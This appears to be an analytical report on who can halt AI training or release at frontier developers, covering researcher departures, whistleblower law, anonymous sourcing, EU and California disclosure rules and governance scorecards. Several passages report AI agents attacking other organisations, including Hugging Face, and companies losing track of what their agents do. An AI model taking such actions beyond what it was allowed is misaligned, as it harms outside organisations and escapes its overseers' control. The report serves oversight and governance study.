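Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September looked more promising because he worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He may well know who can stop a run. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had no shares to protect. Yet his charge of gambling with people's lives is a judgement about the whole industry. Anthropic's alignment lead partly agreed with him, conceding that the company has no clear solution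 for aligning such systems, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The concession supports Coxon's view of the danger, but neither statement identifies who could order a halt.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

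OpenAI denies this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The three know what their managers told them, but OpenAI hasn't published the results of its investigation, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Remaining staff can't check either, so the dispute can frighten them even if OpenAI is right.

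The researchers addressed their protest to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. This list is weak evidence of who has a reputation for power, though Floyd Hunter might have counted it, because an outsider could have picked most of the same names from OpenAI's published documents.

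Former insiders gave more specific evidence about releases in *Musk v. Altman*, such as Helen Toner's account of how the board learned of ChatGPT's launch. A lawyer can ask a witness about a particular decision on a particular model, which someone writing a resignation statement could choose to leave out. A court can also compel answers that a departure agreement would discourage.

### Who leaves and who talks

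People who distrust a company's leaders are more likely to leave, and more likely to speak publicly once they have left. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 100 employees think Alice would ignore a recommended halt, and 80 trust her. If half of the 20 leave and half of those leavers speak publicly, outsiders hear five critics. If a tenth of the 80 leave and one in twenty of those leavers speaks publicly, outsiders hear 0.4 defenders on average. Critics then outnumber defenders in public by more than twelve to one, although four times as many employees trusted Alice as distrusted her.

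This distorts opinions more than it distorts reports of particular events. If one of the five critics saw Alice override a halt, then she overrode it, even if many contented colleagues stayed at the company. The critics may also distrust her because they saw more than the others did.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He thought those who left broadly shared his views but didn't claim to know each person's reasons. Several joined competitors, which gives them freedom to criticise OpenAI and an interest in doing so.

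Safety researchers also speak publicly more often than the engineers who run computing clusters, partly because reporters treat the researchers' departures as news. At Larkfield, Joan runs the safety tests and knows whether anyone acted on her warning. Nobody would report the resignation of Tom, the engineer on duty, but he knows who phoned to tell him to end the job or leave it running, which would be more useful for an authority map.

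Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. OpenAI removed the head of its Preparedness team in July 2024, and his successor had stepped down by April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had by then consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Leike and Kokotajlo had left before these changes. An analyst should therefore date former employees' evidence by their last day of work, even if they testify years later.

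### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to punish "covered employees" for reporting certain dangers or to stop them from doing so, including by contract. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists or the public.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary ambiguous. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars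 in damage. A report that the company overruled a decision to halt a dangerous model might qualify, but a general loss of confidence in the leadership, which most departing employees have described, probably would not.

According to LawAI, the law protects other employees only when they report a violation of the law itself. Since the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, Tom could report that Larkfield had broken a written promise to stop. If the framework never specified when Larkfield must stop, he would have much less to report, so a vague framework also weakens protection for employees who might report the company.

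| Person at Larkfield | Senate Bill 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, who runs the safety tests | Dangers and violations | Covered |
| Tom, the engineer on duty | Probably violations only | Covered |
| A contractor who tests models | Not covered | Covered |
| Joan, after she has left | Unclear, since the clause refers only to employees | Covered |

Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also doesn't cover staff whose contracts fall under another state's or country's law, which would include many people at a London laboratory. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people and certain threats.

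The law does create a new reporting channel inside large developers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Joan could therefore reach Larkfield's board without going through Alice, but a quarterly summary could arrive long after a training run has finished.

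The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Other federal proposals could weaken California's law before Congress passes a replacement. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would cancel most of California's AI law, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. California's whistleblower protections might survive either proposal because they are in the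 labor code, separate from the rules on publishing frameworks. But if the framework rules no longer applied, Tom would not have a violation to report.

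## How far can reports based on anonymous sources be trusted?

An employee who tells a journalist about a disputed halt risks losing their job, and California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't protect reports to the press. Many such accounts are therefore anonymous. They are fairly trustworthy about events that many people could see, such as a reorganisation, but less so about why a company's leaders acted, because few people know that first-hand.

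### From a tip to a published report

Suppose the head of research at an AI company stops a training run. Someone in the chief executive's office then phones the engineer on duty and tells him to restart it. The engineer mentions this to the head of safety testing, and both of them talk to a reporter. The newspaper writes that the chief executive overruled the halt, "according to two people familiar with the matter". Only the engineer has direct knowledge of the phone call, and even he doesn't know who decided to restart the run.

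Newsrooms have rules to catch this kind of problem. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists that two or more sources are better than one. Reuters publishes a story from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and the story has passed a special authorisation procedure. The Associated Press (AP) is stricter. Its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* says that an unnamed source must always have direct knowledge, managers must approve any anonymous material, and reporters routinely need more than one independent source.

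The New York Times tightened its rules on unnamed sources in March 2016, in a memo that Poynter (2016) published in full. If a story's main news rests entirely on unnamed sources, the executive editor or one of two deputies normally has to approve it. At least one editor must know who each unnamed source is.

Documents and replies from the company provide further checks. AP reporters who rely on leaked documents must explain, as far as they can, how they got them. Reuters requires its journalists to give the subjects of allegations a chance to respond. At Larkfield, a reporter who asked Alice for comment might learn that Peter had agreed to the restart after a second test.

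None of this guarantees that a report is true. An editor who knows Tom's name still doesn't know what Alice decided. AP's requirement of independent sources would exclude Joan, but only if the reporter asked how she knew. The Houston Chronicle more strictly requires two sources with the same first-hand knowledge, unless one is as authoritative as a police chief discussing an investigation (Sullivan, 2017, *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage*).

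Readers also can't tell whether a newsroom followed its own rules. Daniel Okrent, who examined readers' complaints as the Times's public editor, wrote in a 2004 column that outsiders couldn't check whether an editor really knew each source (reproduced in Artspeak's *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today*). Sullivan, who later held the same job, wrote that the paper had often failed to carry out its policy effectively (Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, *May the Source Be With You, But Not Anonymously*, 2016). In 2015 the Times relied on unnamed sources to report that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, and then had to back away from the claim.

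"People familiar with the matter" are best treated as a single second-hand account unless the reporter specifies that they witnessed the event, learned of it separately or provided a document. The usual explanations for anonymity add little. In 2010 the New York Times's standards editor, Phil Corbett, complained that the paper had described sources as "not authorized" to speak nearly 300 times in a year, which was usually obvious, according to CJR's *NYT Internal Memo Addresses Anonymous Sourcing* (2010). He wanted reporters to answer more useful questions, such as whether the company had fired the source (quoted in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*).

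### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Sam Altman back as chief executive, Reuters published a report that seemed to explain why the board had dismissed him. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several researchers had sent the directors a letter warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve some grade-school mathematics problems.

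If the report was right, OpenAI's researchers could get a warning about a model to the board, and the board had acted on one. An account of who can halt training or release would need to include both facts. But the report combines three claims that need separate evidence: researchers wrote a letter, the directors received it, and it contributed to the dismissal.

Reuters said it had been unable to see the letter and that the staff who wrote it had not responded to its questions. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reports that The Messenger, a news site, soon cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who said it wasn't clear that anyone had ever written one. It is still unclear whether the letter existed.

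The second claim is probably false. Copies of the Reuters story differ on it. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) says the researchers "wrote" a letter to the board, which doesn't establish that they delivered it. The Messenger's two sources and a person who spoke to The Verge denied that the board had received it. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also stated flatly that no such letter had reached the directors.

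Those denials may not be independent, because The Verge's source could be one of The Messenger's. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* points out that The Verge relied on a single person. Still, people close to the directors were well placed to know what the directors had received. They also had little to gain from denying that the board had been warned about a threat to humanity, since critics were attacking it for not explaining itself and such a warning would have been a good explanation.

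The evidence that the letter contributed to the dismissal is weaker still. Reuters' sources described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances, and OpenAI's summary of the later WilmerHale review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to safety concerns. The strongest evidence is a message in which Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reportedly told staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. If so, her message does not independently confirm those reports.

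The claim also became stronger as other outlets repeated it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* said the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing the model, although it also reported The Verge's denial. Reuters' sources had described a letter and a list of grievances, but an analyst who relied on that sentence would have recorded that the board halted a release.

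Reuters seems to have followed its rules. It had two sources, asked the supposed writers for comment and disclosed that it had not seen the letter. Readers could therefore see the report's weaknesses, but its most important claim was still doubtful.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The August 2026 dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks.

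An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin noted that the reassignment of responsibilities was therefore undisputed, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

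The two sides disagree mainly about whether a team still exists when its work is divided in this way. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, so the Financial Times may have described the last step of a reorganisation that began more than a year earlier. OpenAI may still use the old name for people who work in different teams. A list of the team's members in June and August 2026 would help settle the disagreement.

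OpenAI's denial is more useful than the leak for working out who holds authority. In it, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that the leaders of all three risk areas report to Jain. Whichever account is right, the same people decide on a release, because the 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns no duties to the preparedness team by name.

The information that reaches the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive may have changed. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain might, but only if each research leader tells her what matters, and the spokesperson didn't mention her having any power to stop a training run or a launch.

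Many outlets carried the story, which made it look better supported than it was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* both relied on the Financial Times. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) presented the disputed claim as fact.

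Suppose an article in a careful newspaper is four times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at even odds, one such article raises its probability to 80 per cent, and a second article with its own independent sources raises it to about 94 per cent. Articles that only repeat the first add nothing, because other outlets would have repeated it whether or not it was true. An analyst who mistook the original and four copies for five independent reports would put the probability at 99.9 per cent instead of 80.

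Outlets that repeat a report can also introduce errors. Engadget and Constantin were relaying the same report, but Engadget referred to "staff cuts" while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment and should have.

The same caution applies to denials. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson in the same words that The Next Web received, so the two denials count as one piece of evidence.

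### A leak that OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI pushed back much less on a similar report six months earlier. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had broken up a group created in 2024 to promote its mission and moved its seven members to other teams. The article's opening gave no source beyond "Platformer has learned".

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported on 11 February that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch. Confirmation therefore took ten days at most. The reorganisation had happened during the preceding weeks, so outsiders dating it from the press coverage would have placed it too late.

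This success is little evidence of how often more damaging leaks are accurate. OpenAI lost almost nothing by confirming that seven people had new jobs. If a leak claimed that Altman had approved a release against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, confirming it would do the company much more harm, so OpenAI would probably answer more slowly, or not at all, even if the claim were true.

### Who gains from a leak?

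People inside a dispute often talk to reporters because they want to win it. Joan might leak the restart at Larkfield, hoping that public pressure will make Alice stop the run again. Alice's press officer might then call the same reporter and say, also anonymously, that Joan's test was faulty. Both could be telling the truth and still mislead by leaving something out.

Companies use anonymity too. AP complains that paid spokespeople sometimes find it inconvenient to be named, even when giving official information, and urges its journalists to resist. Reuters forbids its journalists to quote a source saying one thing on the record and contradicting it anonymously. Without that rule, a company could publicly deny a dispute while privately giving reporters its version of it.

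A source's motive is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it, and it matters less when others can easily verify the claim. In 2025 an unnamed OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's framework doesn't identify. The spokesperson had an interest in making OpenAI's governance look orderly, but lying about who chaired the group would have been foolish, because hundreds of employees could have contradicted it. Motive matters more for a claim about why Alice restarted a run, because perhaps three people could contradict it and all of them work for her.

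Reporters can also have personal ties to the industry they cover. Platformer's article on the mission alignment team discloses that the writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI confirmed the article's central facts, but readers can still take the tie into account.

### Would outsiders know anything without anonymity?

Journalists defend anonymous sourcing by arguing that important stories would otherwise go unreported (NPR, *Who said that?*, 2025). For AI companies, the argument is that without it the public would know almost nothing about what happens below board level. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* quotes an editor who found it "almost impossible to get people who know anything to talk", although he was referring to government officials.

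Anonymous sources sometimes make claims about who has authority in practice that have no counterpart in a safety framework. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI removed as head of preparedness in 2024, had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The claim comes with no example of a decision that Mądry won or lost. It is also an opinion, and AP's rules allow anonymous sources to provide only information.

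Insiders may not know much either. Another former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" because safety procedures at OpenAI were so compartmentalised. Anonymity lets such a person speak without risk, but their account is still limited to what they knew.

The defence also overstates how much depends on anonymity. Murati and Ilya Sutskever described OpenAI's internal conflicts under oath and under their own names. But Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after Altman's dismissal, and only because of a lawsuit. Anonymous reports are often the only evidence available while a decision to halt or launch can still be changed.

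That is a strong reason to publish them, but it doesn't make any particular report more accurate. If Tom's account is the only evidence of what happened at Larkfield, the map should record a restart after a call from Alice's office and leave the decision-maker blank. Alice's name can be added once a document, a second witness to the call or Alice herself confirms that she made the decision.

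## What do laws and official inquiries make companies disclose about their governance?

California and the European Union now have disclosure rules for the largest AI developers, but neither makes a company publish who can stop a training run. The European rules call for more detail than California's about who is responsible for what, though much of it goes only to a regulator.

### California's framework rule

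Senate Bill 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total. The strictest duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small lab inside a big corporation can count as a large developer.

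A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Two bear directly on authority. One is how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The other is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Neither requires the company to name a person, job title or committee. The list doesn't include the decision to start, continue or stop a training run.

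Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, publishes this sentence: "Senior leadership reviews all risk assessments before we release a model or use it extensively, and our board oversees the process." That would probably meet the disclosure requirements on both subjects. But an analyst couldn't tell from it whether Peter, the head of research, can refuse a release or only advise Alice, the chief executive.

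The law makes a framework better evidence than it used to be. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkfield wrote that Ruth's board committee must approve every restart, and Alice restarted a run without asking Ruth, the state could sue. But this also gives Larkfield's lawyers a reason to write "senior leadership" instead of naming who decides, because Alice could then overrule Peter without breaking the framework.

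Vague wording also weakens the duty to disclose changes. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly withdraw a promise to pause. But if Alice took release decisions away from Peter, a framework that assigns these decisions to "senior leadership" would still be accurate, and Larkfield would have nothing to publish.

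The duty to comply covers only the framework. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for security alerts in a blog post. California probably can't fine OpenAI for ignoring that rule unless the company writes it into its framework, though the state might be able to act if the post was misleading.

The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required a safety protocol describing testing procedures "in specific detail", and yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted law has neither requirement. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following its own protocol and sent the attorney general a summary. An auditor might have noticed that Alice kept bypassing Ruth, but only if the protocol gave Ruth a role.

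Without audits, enforcement of California's SB 53 depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and finds only partial or vague alignment. New York was still considering a law when California passed SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell what it will reveal about authority inside companies.

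### Releases produce reports, but halts don't

Under Senate Bill 53, a developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The required contents are mostly basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their framework.

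If Larkfield's framework required Ruth's approval for a release, the last item might lead Larkfield to report that she had given it. But a company must report only when it releases a model. If Peter stopped a training run and Larkfield abandoned the model, Larkfield would not have to publish a report. These reports can therefore help show who approves releases, but they will rarely show who ordered a halt.

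Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about internal use public, but late amendments made it confidential, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

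Developers must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They have to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. They don't have to explain who first learned of the problem or how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the model. Most kinds of incident in the definition require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an attack by AI agents on another company's computers might not qualify. From 2027 the office must report on these incidents every year, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it will be hard to tie an incident to a company.

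Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the original for five years. If Larkfield blacked out the title of the person who approves releases, readers would know that something was missing. It would be easier for Larkfield to leave the title out when writing the document, because it would not have to explain the omission.

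Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. The current maximum is about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for most frontier developers. Bad publicity therefore probably deters them more than the fine does.

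### Four kinds of responsibility in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them, and one chapter deals with safety and security. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for a model's severe risks into four kinds. At Larkfield, the division might look like this:

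- **Oversight:** Ruth's board committee oversees how the company manages these risks.
- **Ownership:** Peter manages the risks, because his research creates them.
- **Support and monitoring:** A chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products, assesses the risks and monitors how Peter manages them.
- **Assurance:** The head of internal audit tells Ruth's committee whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

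A company that adopts this division is presumed to comply, but it may choose another. The rule for the chief risk officer is the most demanding because it separates the person who checks the work from the people who want to finish it. Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer, might not have qualified for the post. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab and approves its releases, almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

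None of the four responsibilities includes an explicit power to halt a run. A separate rule allows signatories to proceed with development, release or use only if a model's severe risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is stronger than Senate Bill 53 because it covers development, but it doesn't specify who makes the determination. xAI's June 2026 framework uses the same phrase and doesn't specify this either, so a company can evidently copy vague wording about authority from rules meant to clarify it.

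Signatories send much more to the Commission's AI Office than they have to publish. The office receives the complete framework, including a description of how the company allocates responsibility, within five business days of its approval. By the time a model goes on the market, the office has normally also received a report on it. The report must describe how the company decided to go ahead with development, release or use, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The office can also ask for records of other "key decisions", which could well include a decision to halt.

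The public may get only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of the model report must cover the risk results and the safeguards, but it can omit how the company reached its decision.

| Information | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| How the company allocates responsibility | Published, but only in general terms | In full to the AI Office, in summary to the public |
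| How it decided to go ahead with a model | Not required | To the AI Office |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state | To the AI Office, in the model report |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report, usually within 15 days | To the AI Office, usually within 2 to 15 days |
| Who may stop a training run | Not required | Not explicitly required |

Analysts should therefore be careful when the published framework of a company that signed the Code doesn't mention an actor, because the version that the AI Office holds may do so. Even that version might not identify who could have refused, because a company can describe *how* it decided by listing meetings and documents without naming that person.

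Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission (2025) lists xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to GPAI Safeguards, an anonymous website. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

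### What the AI Office has asked for

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, impose fines and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. An authority map for releases in Europe should therefore include the Commission, since it can overrule a company. The fines are much larger than California's. The maximum for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million.

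Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets, one on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other on training data and copyright.

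The Commission did not at first say which developers had received its safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said only that some hadn't received them because her officials were already in close dialogue with those developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The two companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

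On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe and which models caused them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

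Her last remark is the most revealing about authority, because nobody can order a halt over an incident they haven't noticed. No public account of the requests mentions a question about who could have stopped the agents, or when that person found out. The office hasn't published the requests or the replies, so it may have asked.

It may also be unable to require an answer about training. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the office won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. But under the Commission's own guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and companies must assess its risks continuously from then on. Until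 a court or the Commission settles this, the Code's commitment not to proceed with unsafe development may be hard to enforce before a model has caused harm.

### Did the new rules reveal anyone new?

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, illustrates how an invented developer might address both sets of rules. METR doesn't claim that the framework fully complies or reduces risks enough. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU Code. In November METR revised it to take account of Senate Bill 53, adding a section on reports about internal use and another for a log of changes. The November version also has the developer test a model each time effective compute doubles, an interval similar to the one OpenAI dropped from its own framework in 2025. The summary of the August version lets development continue only when the risk "is deemed acceptable",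 again without specifying who decides.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written with both sets of rules in mind, lists who may propose changes to its text but not who can halt a training run. Google's framework no longer names the company's review councils.

Meta became more specific about who decides, replacing an unnamed leadership team with two job titles, while Google, which signed the Code, became vaguer. If Meta did refuse to sign, the Code might explain this difference, because a signatory can give the AI Office the details and publish a summary, but three companies are too few to show that it does.

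The clearest halt power that officials have brought to light is the OpenAI safety committee's power over releases. It came from negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, not from either set of rules. OpenAI wanted their agreement to its restructuring, so they could bargain over particular powers. A general duty to describe governance gives officials much less leverage over the wording.

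Legislators could fix much of this by requiring a company to state which job holder can recommend, decide on, overrule, carry out and end a halt, separately for training, internal use and release. Disclosing job titles would give attackers little they could use. A company might still give the power on paper to a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss, so the list would establish only formal authority. But under a law like California's, which obliges companies to follow their own frameworks, restarting a run without the listed authority would be illegal.

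## What do scorecards of AI companies' governance measure?

The law doesn't require companies to list who can halt a model's training or release, so several groups of researchers grade what companies choose to publish. Their scorecards quickly show which companies have named a decision-maker in writing. They are much weaker evidence of who would win a dispute, because graders rarely see one.

Two scorecards cover governance in detail. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices twice a year, most recently in July. SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks and explains its method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the paper's scores are for older frameworks,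 including the version of Anthropic's policy that still promised to pause.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 |
| Indicators | 37 | 65 |
| Evidence | Public documents, press reports and a questionnaire | Safety frameworks only |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's own researchers |
| Overall scores | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic), out of 4.3 | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
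| Governance scores | F (four companies) to B (Anthropic) | 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic) |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, measures openness more generally. Its 100 indicators cover how companies build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers for reports and received 14. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition to 58, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could do well on most of these indicators without disclosing who can halt a model.

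### From documents to grades

The institute's staff chose the indicators for the AI Safety Index, keeping 35 from the previous edition so that readers could compare results. They collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. They then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, which set out the facts about each company under each indicator.

The outside experts used these sheets to give each company letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

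Letter grades can make small differences in score look large. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and it is graded C in the table of the institute's report and C+ in the text. xAI failed with 0.65, but 0.7 would have been a D-.

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, according to how fully the text covered it, and published the passages and reasoning behind every score. They combined the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic's 34 per cent is the average of 26 for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance.

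### One phrase in Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before a release. The Future of Life Institute quotes this phrase in its sheet on risk governance and notes that the framework does not identify which role makes the decision. The institute's reviewers criticised the lack of clear authority and gave the company a C for safety frameworks. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, because it was unclear which body could halt deployment "independently of executive leadership".

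Outsiders can't work out how much leaving the approver unnamed lowered Google DeepMind's grade, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

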